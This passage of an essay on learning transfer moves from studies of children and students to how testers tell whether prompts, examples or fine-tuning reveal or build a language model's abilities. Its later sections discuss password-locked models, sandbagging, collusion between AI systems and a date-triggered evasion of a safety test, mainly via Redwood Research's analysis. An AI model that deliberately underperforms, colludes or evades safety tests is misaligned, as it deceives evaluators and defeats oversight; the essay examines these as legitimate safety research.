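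Whether a study finds far transfer also depends on the comparison group. People who know they are getting brain training may expect to improve and so try harder on the final test. An *active control group* spends the time on another activity, so that both groups have similar expectations. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training, mostly to see whether these improved children's thinking and schoolwork. The average effects were small to moderate, but better-designed studies tended to find smaller effects.

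*Cognitive Training*, a later review of these and similar meta-analyses, puts the far-transfer effect of working-memory training, music, video games and games that involve physical exercise close to zero in comparisons with active control groups. Too few chess studies have had an active control group to support a firm estimate, but those that did also suggest no far transfer.

Defenders of training can point to a meta-analysis in which active and passive control groups gave similar results. If that is right, expectations may explain less of the apparent benefit than critics suppose. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites this meta-analysis, though it finds almost no evidence of far transfer itself. Defenders can also argue that computer drills are too artificial. *Formal String Instrument Training in a Class Setting* reports gains in several general abilities among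 primary-school children, and argues that playing music is complex and varied enough to train skills that other activities also need. Defenders can also cite Barnett and Ceci against using a single average.

Given these replies, some unusually rich programme might still produce far transfer. But they give little support to the claim that ordinary programmes do, because the far effect is close to zero for several kinds of training, and one positive study of string lessons can't outweigh that.

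The fourth graders who carried a rule from ramps to plants faced a new task that was far from the first in time, place and subject, but it needed exactly the rule they had learned. A reasoning puzzle may come the day after n-back training and on the same computer, but matching letters teaches no method for solving it. Both results are compatible with the theory of identical elements if a general rule can count as an element. They also show why calling a task "far" is a poor way to predict whether transfer will happen.

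### A narrow skill may be old or new

If a gain is large on the trained task, smaller on near tasks and absent on far ones, the person has probably acquired or shown a narrow skill. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* points out, however, that a gain on a near task may come from a real improvement in the underlying ability or from a strategy that works on both tasks. The student who memorised digits, for example, would have passed many near tests.

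You can't tell where a skill came from by how narrow it is. The digit student's skill was extremely narrow, and months of practice had plainly built it. But a skill that a child had before the examiner helped can be just as narrow. Even if Nina has long added grapes at home by counting them all, she may fail the missing-ducks problem, just like a child who learned the method from the examiner five minutes ago.

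The illustrative figures from Nina's earlier test show roughly how much a failure should count. After she solved a new problem of the practised kind alone, the chances were 50 per cent that the hint had revealed her ability and 44 per cent that it had built it. If she then fails the missing-ducks problem, the chances become 29 and 61 per cent, because a child who has only just picked up a method is more likely to be stuck with its simplest form. If she had been given a month of lessons instead of one hint, the same failure would leave the two chances almost equal, at 42 and 43 per cent.

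Suppose the far problem is so remote that only one in ten children who could already add would solve it, and one in twenty who had just learned. Failure then leaves the chances at about 49 and 46 per cent, close to where they started. An examiner can check for this by giving the problem to people who certainly have the ability. Researchers did something similar with folk tales. Over 90 per cent of Chinese students in a preliminary study could recall the main points of the elephant story, but only 68 per cent of seventh graders reported thinking of the story when they faced a problem it would have helped them solve.

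## Does failure to transfer show that nothing was learned?

The seventh graders who knew the story of the weighed elephant didn't always think of it when it would have helped. A tester who saw only their answers might have concluded that some had never heard it. In experiments, psychologists have measured how often people overlook a solution they were given a few minutes earlier.

### Knowing a solution without using it

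The best-known of these experiments use the puzzle about the doctor, the rays and the tumour. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave it to 50 undergraduates without any help, and only 8 per cent thought of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Another 47 first read the story of the general who splits up an army to capture a fortress. The researchers told them that the story might contain a hint and let them look back at it, and 76 per cent found at least the main part of the solution.

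In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories in what looked like a memory experiment. One story was about the general, and the other two, about wine merchants and identical twins, were no help with the tumour. After a short break, all the students got the tumour puzzle and had to rely on their memory of the stories. Only 12 were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, so the rest had to see the connection for themselves.

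| What the students had | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story (from the earlier experiment) | 50 | 8% |
| The memorised stories | 15 | 20% |
| The memorised stories and a hint to use them | 12 | 92% |

The 20 per cent is only three of 15 students. Two of them gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student saw the connection unprompted. Forgetting can't explain the difference, because the two groups remembered the general's story about equally well (34 of its 43 details without the hint and 32 with it).

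These groups were small, but the pattern held across Gick and Holyoak's experiments from 1980 and 1983. According to a summary by Pedone et al. (2001), about 10 per cent of people solved the puzzle with no story, about 30 per cent solved it with the story alone, and about another 50 per cent solved it after a hint to use the story.

The last experiment in Gick and Holyoak's 1980 paper gives some evidence that the hint didn't work just by giving something away or making people try again. Of 37 students who studied only the general's story, 16 solved the puzzle without a hint. The researchers then told the other 21 to try using the story, and 12 of them succeeded. Ten more students went through the same procedure with the story about identical twins. One had solved the puzzle before reading the story, and none of the other nine solved it, even after the same suggestion.

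So the hint was little help to people who had read nothing relevant. The story had given students the solution, and the hint revealed that they had it. They were much like Flavell's children, who could rehearse but didn't.

### A test that needs its own hint

This is awkward for anyone who uses transfer tasks to find out whether help has worked. Suppose Nina fails the missing-ducks problem, which asks how many ducks arrived if there were three and now there are seven. To avoid concluding too quickly that she learned nothing, the examiner says, "Remember what you did with the tokens." Nina puts out three tokens, adds more until there are seven, and says that four ducks arrived.

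Nina has now had help again, so her success has the same three possible explanations as before. The reminder may have revealed what she had learned from the earlier problems. It may also have led her to work out something new, such as adding tokens until she reaches a total. The examiner set the transfer task to find out what the first hint had done, and now has to find out what the reminder did as well.

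Another transfer task would only repeat the difficulty, but the examiner can use a comparison group, as with hint counts, by giving the same problem and reminder to similar children who haven't had the lesson. Their reminder would have to be something like "You could use the tokens." Gick and Holyoak's students with the irrelevant story were such a group. Researchers now often give the same problem with and without a hint, which Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe as a way to study how people retrieve earlier problems from memory.

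The cue should also be vague. Gick and Holyoak never told students which story was relevant or how it matched the puzzle. Even so, their hint made the task easier by narrowing the search from everything the students knew to three stories, which they could try one at a time. Gick and Holyoak point out that nobody could try every possibility in ordinary life, where almost anything in memory might be useful.

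The summary figures from Pedone et al. give a rough idea of how much a failure should count. Suppose a tester thinks a student is equally likely to have read the general's story or not. Without a hint, about 70 per cent of people who have read it fail, and so do 90 per cent of people who haven't. An unaided failure therefore lowers the probability that the student has read the story only from 50 per cent to 44. After a hint, about 20 per cent of those who have read it still fail. If the hint doesn't help those who haven't, a failure after the hint lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 18.

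### The case that transfer is rare

Douglas Detterman took a much harsher view of the research in the opening chapter of *Transfer on Trial* (1993). Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, quote Detterman's main claims that most studies fail to find transfer and that the rest find it only "by the most generous of criteria". Detterman defined transfer as the degree to which people will repeat a behaviour in a new situation, and concluded that transfer in this sense is rare and that its likelihood depends on how similar the two situations are.

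Counting successes that follow a cue is clearly a generous criterion. The students who succeeded after the hint were partly following an instruction, since the experimenter had told them where to look. A sceptic can fairly exclude those successes and treat the 20 per cent, or even the one student in 15, as the important figure.

The sceptics are also right that it matters whether the problems look alike. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), beginners in statistics or computer programming often use one example as a guide to another, but are much less likely to do so unprompted when the two problems come from different subjects and look different. A doctor who knows the general's solution but can't use it until a psychologist mentions it isn't much better off than one who has never heard it. In *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer*, Schwartz calls this "inert knowledge", a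 term from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Schwartz argues that students who do well on a chapter test and badly later often remember the material but can't tell which of their concepts applies.

Detterman's remedy was to teach people what you want them to know, rather than teach something else and hope it carries over. When Econlib (2011) quoted this advice on its blog, one reader replied that it works for teaching existing economic theory but not for teaching someone to imagine a new one. There is no established procedure for that, so teachers have to hope for some transfer.

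If Detterman is right, schools shouldn't count on transfer, and testers shouldn't read much into its absence. If people seldom use even what they have certainly learned unless prompted, someone who gets no prompt will probably fail a transfer task whether or not they learned anything.

### When young children do transfer

Experiments with preschoolers suggest that transfer is more common under the right conditions. Ann Brown and Mary Jo Kane (1988) gave young children pairs of problems that looked different but had the same solution. A child might learn that a mechanic can reach a high shelf by standing on a stack of tyres, and then have to help a farmer who has only bales of hay. Even three-year-olds became much better at transferring solutions after a few pairs, apparently because they had come to expect one problem to help with the next.

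It also helped if children thought about why a solution worked. Bransford and Schwartz cite Brown and Kane's work among the evidence that people transfer more when they learn with understanding, as the children who knew about refraction did in Judd's dart experiment. Several examples can help too. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested the idea that people can form a *schema*, or general outline of a type of problem and its solution, from concrete examples. Someone who has compared the general's attack with another story about converging forces may notice what the stories have in common, and then more easily see that the tumour problem is of the same type.

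A run of paired problems seems to be a cue in itself. By the third pair, the experimenter has more or less told the child to look back at the previous problem, so Brown and Kane's results don't show how often children transfer without encouragement. They do count against the idea that young children are unable to transfer. They also suggest that children can learn the habit of looking back for a useful example. If so, a child who fails the first transfer task may have learned the solution but not yet have the habit of looking back for it.

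### Tests with something to learn from

Bransford and Schwartz think transfer looks rare partly because of how psychologists test for it. They call the usual method *sequestered problem solving*, because the experimenter keeps people away from outside information, as a court does with a jury. People get one attempt at the new problem, with no books or colleagues and no chance to revise their answer. Bransford and Schwartz want researchers to also test *preparation for future learning*, which is how well earlier experience equips someone to learn something new. The idea is close to the dynamic approach to transfer that Bransford had already supported with Brown and the Illinois group.

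In one study, fifth graders and college students had to write a plan to save the bald eagles in their state. The college students wrote and spelled better, but neither group's plans were close to adequate. None of the college students mentioned, for example, that baby eagles can imprint on the people who feed them. But when the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the fifth graders asked how big eagles are and what they eat. The college students were more likely to ask what kind of ecosystem supports eagles, or whether today's threats are the same as the original ones.

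Good questions are only indirect evidence of readiness to learn. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005) acknowledge in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* that the study didn't test whether the college students then learned more about eagles. College students are also older than fifth graders and differ from them in many other ways, so their schooling may not fully explain the difference in their questions.

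A 1998 experiment by Schwartz and Bransford did include a lecture that students could learn from. Before the lecture, one group of college students looked for patterns in simplified data from classic memory experiments. Another group summarised a chapter that described the same experiments and explained the results. A third group analysed the data twice and heard no lecture.

About a week later, everyone read about a new experiment and predicted its results. The students who had analysed the data and heard the lecture made more than twice as many correct predictions as either of the other groups. Analysing the data had helped little by itself, so a test given before the lecture would have made the analysis look useless.

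### The double-transfer experiment

Schwartz and Martin (2004) turned this idea into a general design, which Schwartz and his co-authors describe in their 2005 chapter. The subject was how to compare scores from different sets, as when a teacher grades on a curve. Suppose Ana scores 80 on a test with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, and Ben scores 85 on another test with an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 10. Both are ten points above average. To compare them fairly, one calculates a *standardised score*:

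standardised score = (score − average) ÷ standard deviation

Ana's is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 and Ben's is 10 ÷ 10 = 1, so Ana did better compared with the rest of the class.

Ninth graders spent two weeks on the same statistics lessons. On the last day, they worked on problems such as whether one athlete had beaten the high-jump record by a more impressive margin than another had beaten the javelin record. Some students spent about half an hour trying to invent their own method, and none found one that worked in general. The teacher taught the others a method that involved marking regions on a graph of the scores, then corrected their mistakes as they practised it.

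All the students later took a test. Half the test papers included a worked example showing how to calculate standardised scores, followed by a similar problem to solve in the same way. Nearly everyone who got the example followed it correctly. The problem that most interested the researchers came near the end, and asked which of two students from different biology classes had done better in their class. It gave only the averages and deviations, not the full lists of scores, so the students couldn't repeat what they had done on the last day of lessons.

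The design therefore had four groups, and the table shows how often each solved the biology problem.

| Last day's lesson | No worked example in the test | Worked example in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to invent a method | Low | About twice as often as the other groups |
| Learned and practised a method | Low | Low |

An ordinary transfer test would have produced only the middle column, which shows no advantage for either lesson. The last column shows a large difference. Schwartz and his co-authors call the design *double transfer* because students have to use something from the lesson to learn from the worked example, and then use what they learned from the example on a new problem. The students who had practised the teacher's method could copy the example's steps, but this didn't help them on the later problem. Those who had struggled to invent a method seem to have understood what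 the steps were for.

As far as anyone could tell, none of the inventing students could calculate standardised scores before they saw the worked example, since none had found a general method. They had learned what such a method has to do, and the worked example then taught them the method. In the tumour experiments, by contrast, the students already had the whole solution and needed only to be reminded of it. So someone who fails a transfer test may already have the ability, or may only be ready to learn it. A tester can bring out an existing ability with a cue, but someone who is only ready to learn needs new information.

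It is less certain that inventing generally prepares students better than being told. *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) reports that telling adolescents the procedures and concepts before they solved physics problems could undermine their learning of the underlying structure. But TIE, a publication for teachers in international schools, describes research in which worked examples generally prepared students better than inventing did. Students who failed to invent a suitable solution learned less, possibly because they held on to their own poor ideas. This conflicts with Schwartz and Martin's result, in which the inventors did better even though nobody found a general method.

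One of Gick and Holyoak's experiments also supports giving people the solution. They asked 45 students how the general could capture the fortress, and 22 thought of sending small groups down different roads. The researchers told all the students that the first problem might help with the tumour, but only 41 per cent of those 22 solved the tumour problem, compared with 76 per cent of those who had read the same fortress solution in a story. The students who worked out the fortress solution themselves had usually suggested about three plans, which may have made it harder to pick out the useful one.

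The double-transfer design in Schwartz and Martin's experiment showed that the two lessons had different effects, which a test with nothing to learn from would have missed. This is true whichever lesson turns out to be better.

### Looking for whatever carries over

The education researcher Joanne Lobato objects that in most transfer studies, researchers decide in advance what should carry over and ignore everything else. Lobato proposes looking instead for *actor-oriented transfer*, which is any influence of a learner's earlier experience on a new task, whether or not it leads to the right answer. In one of Lobato's examples, students who had learned to find the slope of a staircase were asked to find the slope of a playground slide. Some went wrong because they looked for a part of the slide that resembled a step. An ordinary test would count this as a failure to transfer, even though the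 students were using something they had learned from the staircase.

Nina's wrong answers can be informative in the same way. If she says that ten ducks arrived, she probably got the problem wrong by using the routine she practised. If she says five, as she did at the beginning, she may only be guessing. Both answers score zero, but "ten" is much better evidence that she has kept something from the lesson.

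School principals made similar mistakes when Schwartz and his co-authors gave them the eagle problem. Only one, a former biology teacher, came up with a workable plan. Some suggested bringing in adult eagles from places that had more of them, as people have done with wolves. This doesn't work for eagles, partly because they imprint on their territory, but the principals were plainly drawing on something they knew. They were also cautious about the idea and started searching online for better information without being told to.

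One objection is that this makes transfer too easy to find. Every answer to a new problem reflects earlier experience of some kind. If any such influence counts, a researcher can find transfer in every study by describing the answers in the right way. Some researchers conclude that transfer is everywhere. Schwartz and his co-authors also mention that Carraher and Schliemann think the concept has too much baggage to be worth improving.

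The objection is serious if the question is whether a particular lesson had an effect. A wrong answer may come from that lesson, but it may equally come from home, another lesson or the wording of the problem. A researcher can meet the objection by predicting the mistake and including a group who had a different lesson. If students who learned about slope on staircases look for steps in the slide, and students who learned on smooth ramps don't, the staircase lesson very probably caused the mistake. Lobato's approach is a good way to find out how a student is thinking, but without that comparison it gives only weak evidence about where the thinking came from.

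### What different patterns of failure mean

Someone who fails even with a cue may still have kept some of what they learned. People who once studied algebra or a foreign language often learn it faster the second time, even if they can't consciously remember any of it. Psychologists call the time or effort they save *savings in relearning*. Schwartz and his co-authors illustrate this with a comedy routine about a "Five-Minute University", which teaches only what the average graduate remembers five years after college. For someone who took two years of Spanish, that is "How are you?" and "Very well, thank you." The five-minute student would do as well as the graduate on an ordinary test, but if both then took a Spanish course, the graduate would probably learn much faster.

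A tester can therefore give the new problem alone, then the same problem with a cue, then a second lesson. The steps need to come in that order because the cue and the lesson both change what the person can do. In the table, "fast" means faster than similar people who never had the first lesson.

| New problem, alone | With a cue | Relearning | What the tester can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Not needed | Not needed | The person can use the ability without help. The first lesson may have revealed it or built it, or made no difference. |
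| Fail | Pass | Not needed | The person probably knew something useful and didn't notice that it applied, as long as people who missed the lesson usually fail with the same cue. |
| Fail | Fail | Fast | The person may have kept part of the lesson or been readier to learn because of it, or may simply be a quick learner. |
| Fail | Fail | Slow | There is no sign that the lesson left anything behind. The first success may have been supplied, or the cue and the second lesson may have been badly chosen. |

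Fast relearning is easier to interpret if we know how long the person took the first time. If Nina needed 12 hints to learn to add with tokens and needs only two a month later, she has probably kept something from the first lesson, although she may also have practised at home since then. If she needed two hints both times, there are no savings.

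## What does a model's success on new tasks after a prompt or a few examples show?

A first lesson can speed up a second only if the learner retains something from the first. A prompt doesn't change a language model's weights, so the model will fail as before once the prompt is deleted, whether the prompt revealed an ability or built one.

Suppose a model fails a six-step word problem, then gets it right with each of three prompts. The first prompt contains the solution, so it supplies the answer. The second adds "write out each step", which reveals an ability the model already had. The third explains an unusual method that wasn't in the model's training, which builds an ability that lasts only for that conversation.

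### Keep the prompt and change the task

A more informative test keeps the prompt in place and sets a new problem.

| What the prompt contains | Old problem, prompt deleted | New problem, prompt kept |
|---|---|---|
| The solution to the old problem | Fail | Fail |
| "Write out each step" | Fail | Pass |
| An explanation of an unfamiliar method | Fail | Pass |

Success on new tasks shows that the help didn't just supply the answers but, as with Nina, it doesn't show whether the help revealed the ability or built it. Here, though, the tester can read all the help. The prompt "Write out each step" contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do the arithmetic.

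Another advantage is that one prompt doesn't affect a model's next attempt, so an examiner can compare two prompts on the same model. Comparing two hints with children takes two groups, because a child like Nina has already had the first hint when she gets the second.

The effects of fine-tuning last, so a tester can retest a fine-tuned model without giving it help and then try it on tasks more and less similar to those it was trained on, as an examiner would with a child.

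In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer an informal definition that fits this way of testing. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of problems. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself provide the capability. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate single words from French may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French dictionary. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because somebody may yet find a better prompt. The tester also has to judge which prompts are reasonable.

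Some tests now consist entirely of dictionary-like prompts. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 documents containing information that was very unlikely to be in the models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an imaginary fleet of delivery drones. The model has to use each document to do several tasks, such as deciding court cases. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks. In a check without the documents, the success rate was below 1 per cent. Newer models may well score higher, but the comparison shows that the documents supplied information the models didn't have.

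Even with the documents, the model had to find the relevant law and apply it to the case, and Dou and colleagues point out that this reasoning comes from the model. A correct answer can therefore depend on both supplied knowledge and an ability the model already had.

### Do examples teach a task or identify it?

Users often put solved examples in a prompt, such as several film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review to mark. Models usually do better with such examples, and researchers call this *in-context learning*. The new review is a small transfer test, since its answer isn't in the prompt. But the examples may have taught the model to judge reviews, or they may only have indicated which familiar task the user wanted.

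Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separated these possibilities by putting wrong answers in the examples. They usually gave each model 16 examples, and in one version they chose every answer at random. A model learning the task from these examples should have learned nonsense. Across models of up to 175 billion weights, replacing correct answers with random ones mostly lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did better than with no examples.

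Other parts of the examples mattered more. In most of the set-ups Min and colleagues tried, replacing the texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. When models predicted an answer directly from the text, replacing the possible answers with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. So the examples helped largely by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out.

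A theoretical result suggested the same conclusion. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that, under mild assumptions, a model trained on text that mixes many hidden tasks can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from examples. They concluded that this has more to do with identifying the task than with learning it. On this account, the examples help the model identify the task, as hearing "this is a question about counting" would help Nina.

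But the results with random answers show only that models didn't need correct examples for tasks they could probably do already. Correct examples might matter a great deal on an unfamiliar task.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes *task recognition*, in which the model identifies a task it saw in training, from *task learning*, in which it learns a new link between questions and answers. The paper compares three kinds of example on 16 classification datasets.

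| Answers in the examples | "A wonderful film" | "Two dull hours" | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | Recognition and learning |
| Random | negative | negative | Recognition |
| Abstract | 1 | 0 | Mostly learning |

When the examples had random answers, models did better than chance, but using larger models or more examples helped little. When the examples had abstract answers, small models did poorly however many they were given, while large models improved with more examples. With 32 of these abstract examples, the largest models scored well above their results with random answers, and sometimes about as well as with correct ones.

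This is good evidence that large models learn something new from the examples, but they may learn very little. A model that marks favourable reviews with a 1 has learned what the 1 means, but its ability to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones probably came from earlier training. Similarly, the third grader who could fill in a box but had never seen *x* needed to learn what the *x* meant. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may connect the new pattern to a concept from training, which they call an advanced form of recognition.

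### A cipher as a control

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, object that the reviews in Pan's experiment were still in plain English, so a model could recognise the task from them even when the answers were numbers. So they replaced some of the words in the reviews. In one version, they always replaced a given word with the same substitute, so "love" might become "today" every time. In the other, they replaced each occurrence of "love" with a different random word. Both versions look like gibberish, but only the consistent one contains a pattern that a model could learn.

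Given 20 examples, models did better with consistent replacements than with random ones in 13 of 16 comparisons, usually by a few points. On Amazon reviews, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 72.3 per cent with consistent replacements and 64.7 per cent with random ones. Given 50 examples, it scored 82.6 and 72.5 per cent.

The design is good because both versions give the model the same number of examples and the same amount of practice with odd text. Recognition is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since nobody's training data would contain this particular cipher. But the model may not have deciphered anything. If "today" keeps turning up in the favourable reviews, the model can use it as a sign of a favourable review without connecting it to "love". Either way, the model got the information from the examples, so they built an ability, though on a very small scale.

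Fang and colleagues didn't find a larger difference in a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, but Pan and colleagues found that learning grew with size. The two results may be compatible, because Pan's smallest models had less than a twentieth as many weights as the smaller Llama and came from earlier generations. Size may also affect learning a new meaning for a number differently from learning a cipher.

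### An ability that is there but idle

Later research supports the view that recognition and learning can both contribute to a single answer. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, examined *attention heads*, the components of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads mainly pushed the model towards the set of allowed answers (recognition), and a largely separate group pushed it towards the correct answer within that set (learning).

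In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but concludes that it gives models a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. The conclusion follows large-scale tests that accounted for memorised material and the wording of prompts. Accuracy varied between formally similar tasks, which was part of the reason for this conclusion. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, argue that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

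Two experiments from 2026 come closer to testing whether help reveals an ability. In both, sixteen ordinary words are placed at random on a four-by-four grid. The model is given only a long list of these words, made by moving repeatedly from one square to a neighbouring one, so words next to each other in the list are neighbours on the grid. As the list gets longer, the model's internal states come to form a rough map of the grid. The prompt then gives some examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model has to apply the rule to a new word.

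Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that open-weight models got only about 40 per cent right on this grid, even though the map was there. When the prompt stated each word's position outright, some got more than 75 per cent. They could evidently learn the rule, and their main difficulty was using the map. The leading reasoning models of the time did somewhat better but were still unreliable.

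In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) added complete solved demonstrations to the prompt. Each had its words in a different arrangement, so copying an answer from a demonstration would not help. Performance improved in nine models from seven families, and it improved even when the demonstrations used a differently shaped grid.

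To find out why, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple program, to read the map from the models' internal states. It read the map about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the demonstrations hadn't improved the map. But relative to erasing something unrelated, erasing the map damaged the model's answers more when the prompt included demonstrations. The demonstrations had made the model rely more on a map it had already formed.

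This looks much like Flavell's production deficiency, and the evidence for it is better than the experiments with children could provide, because researchers can measure a model's map separately from its answers. But the model's greater use of the map doesn't show whether the demonstrations revealed an existing way of reading such maps or taught it one. And the map itself formed only when the model read the list of words earlier in the same prompt.

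The same difficulty arises with long tasks. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) argues that a model may complete a long task that never appeared as a whole in its training by following a plan that joins subtasks that did appear there. A prompt containing such a plan would reveal the model's existing ability to do the subtasks, but it would build the ability to combine them into the whole task.

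### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

In most of this research, nobody knows for certain what the model could do before it saw the prompt. Researchers can avoid this problem by making a model that has an ability but doesn't normally show it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. With the password, they could measure the models' best performance before the help, a measurement that was missing for the nine-year-olds who learned to rehearse.

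They then fine-tuned the models on good answers without using the password, to see how much of the ability came back. In some experiments, all 512 training examples came from one kind of problem, but the test covered the others too.

| Training examples | Result |
|---|---|
| One area of mathematics, or one level of difficulty | Performance returned across mathematics, about as fully as after training on all of it |
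| One group of subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam | Performance often returned in other subjects, but how much varied |
| Only programming or only mathematics, when both abilities were hidden | Training on one generally brought back the other |
| A kind of problem that the hiding had not covered | Not very effective |

The first three results are evidence that training revealed abilities the model already had, because the training examples could have taught it little about the new tasks. Several hundred computer programs, for example, contain very little that could teach a model to solve competition mathematics. If training had built the abilities from nothing, the improvement should have been largest on the practised problems and much smaller on distant ones, as it was for people who practised memory games. The simpler explanation is that the model had one general habit of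 answering badly, and training on any of the affected problems weakened it. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly suggest that the truth in general may be more prominent in the model than the truth about biology in particular.

Another of their results supports this. They also trained the models on answers from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model that often makes mistakes. The trained models ended up more accurate than Llama 7B, though still well short of their own performance with the password on some tasks. A learner that ends up better than its teacher must have got the difference from somewhere else. (Greenblatt and colleagues think the models may have found it too hard to copy the weak answers complete with their errors.)

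In the last row of the table, the models had the hidden ability, but training in the wrong place did little to bring it back. A tester who didn't know about the password could easily have decided that the ability was missing.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of recovering a model's hidden abilities. They tried different prompts, fine-tuning, and *activation steering*, which directly changes a model's internal states while it is working. They used multiple-choice questions and coding tasks to test password-locked models and a new kind of model in which the hiding was designed to be harder to undo.

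On the multiple-choice questions, prompts brought out the real ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On the code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the harder kind. Combining methods seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever testers can do it.

The code result shows that a tester could try every prompt in the study and wrongly conclude that a model couldn't write the code. Failure with a good set of prompts is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, while success with a short prompt is much stronger evidence that it has one.

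### Recovery or a second education?

The password shows that the model had the ability before the fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning may have taught it the same ability again through a different mechanism instead of restoring the original one. A *control model*, similar in other respects but without the hidden ability, would help determine which happened.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of a model with a hidden ability from 20 per cent to 70. If the same training raises the control model from 20 to only 25, nearly all of the first model's improvement came from something it already had. If the control model reaches 65, the training can teach the task from scratch, and the first model's improvement is almost no evidence of a hidden ability. This problem arises in practice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training on a single example restored performance in models made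 to underperform, but that ordinary models sometimes improved as well.

Facts can make a cleaner test than skills. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from a list of other people's. If a developer tries to remove a thousand birthdays from a model, and retraining on half of them brings back the other half, the retraining can't have taught the model that other half, so those birthdays must still have been in the weights. Attempts at removal do seem to leave much of the information in place. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several methods for making models forget things they learned in their original training. For every method, it recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before the removal, in cases where they still performed well on other tasks.

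Artificial hiding also may not resemble how models naturally fail to show an ability. The password may control something as simple as a switch. An ordinary model might fail because of the prompt's wording, a poor strategy, or the need for several steps to work together, and the training that restores a password-locked ability may not fix any of these problems. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to do the hidden tasks especially well, which may have made those abilities easier to restore.

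They tested part of this worry on very small models that applied a series of simple functions to numbers. Models trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as much data to recover it as models that learned to hide it later through fine-tuning, but they did recover it, and the amount of data was still small. Because this was a toy problem, it is only weak evidence that the larger results would hold for natural failures.

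### When does one score limit another?

Developers often want to know the upper limit of what a model could do more than where its abilities came from. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on some dangerous tasks and tests it on others, and the model scores low. The company would like to conclude that the model will also do badly at similar tasks once people are using it.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what this conclusion requires, using as its main example *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The low score is a reliable limit only if three conditions hold. A model that would sandbag on the test tasks must also sandbag on the training tasks, or the training has nothing to correct. The training must penalise the poor performance, and the penalty must get rid of it.

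The essay illustrates the first condition with a developer who has ten dangerous tasks and randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. Suppose the model sandbags on only one of them, collusion (secretly cooperating with another AI system). There is an even chance that collusion will be in the test set, in which case the model won't be trained on it and its low collusion score will mean very little. With thousands of varied tasks, the training set would almost certainly include some examples of collusion, but few developers have thousands of dangerous tasks.

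The second condition fails if the people who write the training answers are worse at the task than the model. The model may also work best in a way no person would choose. Redwood Research mentions AI agents that checked their score about eight times as often as human experts on the same research problems. Training such an agent to imitate the experts could make it worse.

Even a suitable penalty may not be enough if there are too few examples to change the model's behaviour, or if the model sandbags so rarely that the sandbagging has almost no effect on training.

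To argue that training revealed an ability, a tester needs test tasks that are very different from the training tasks, so that the training can't have taught them. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to evade a safety test whenever it sees the date 2024. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn this, so success after direct training would be weak evidence of what the model could do before. But the more the test tasks differ from the training tasks, the more likely the model is to underperform only on the test. Greenblatt and colleagues' models did something like this when training outside the hidden areas restored little of their performance within them.

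A developer who only needs an upper limit on a model's ability can reasonably train it on tasks close to the test. This may accidentally teach the model a little, making it look more capable than it was, which may lead to unnecessary precautions. Keeping the tasks too far apart is a more serious mistake for this developer, because it may make a dangerous model look safe. A researcher who wants to know whether the ability was there before the training should keep the training and test tasks apart and add a control model.

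Redwood Research also recommends testing the procedure on models with abilities hidden in several ways. If the same training recovers them all, it is more likely to work on a naturally hidden ability too. But researchers can only check for recovery up to a level of performance they have already seen. If nobody has gotten a model to show an ability, researchers have no password to unlock it for comparison, so they can't measure how much the training missed.

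## Can the amount of training needed tell an unlocked skill from a taught one?

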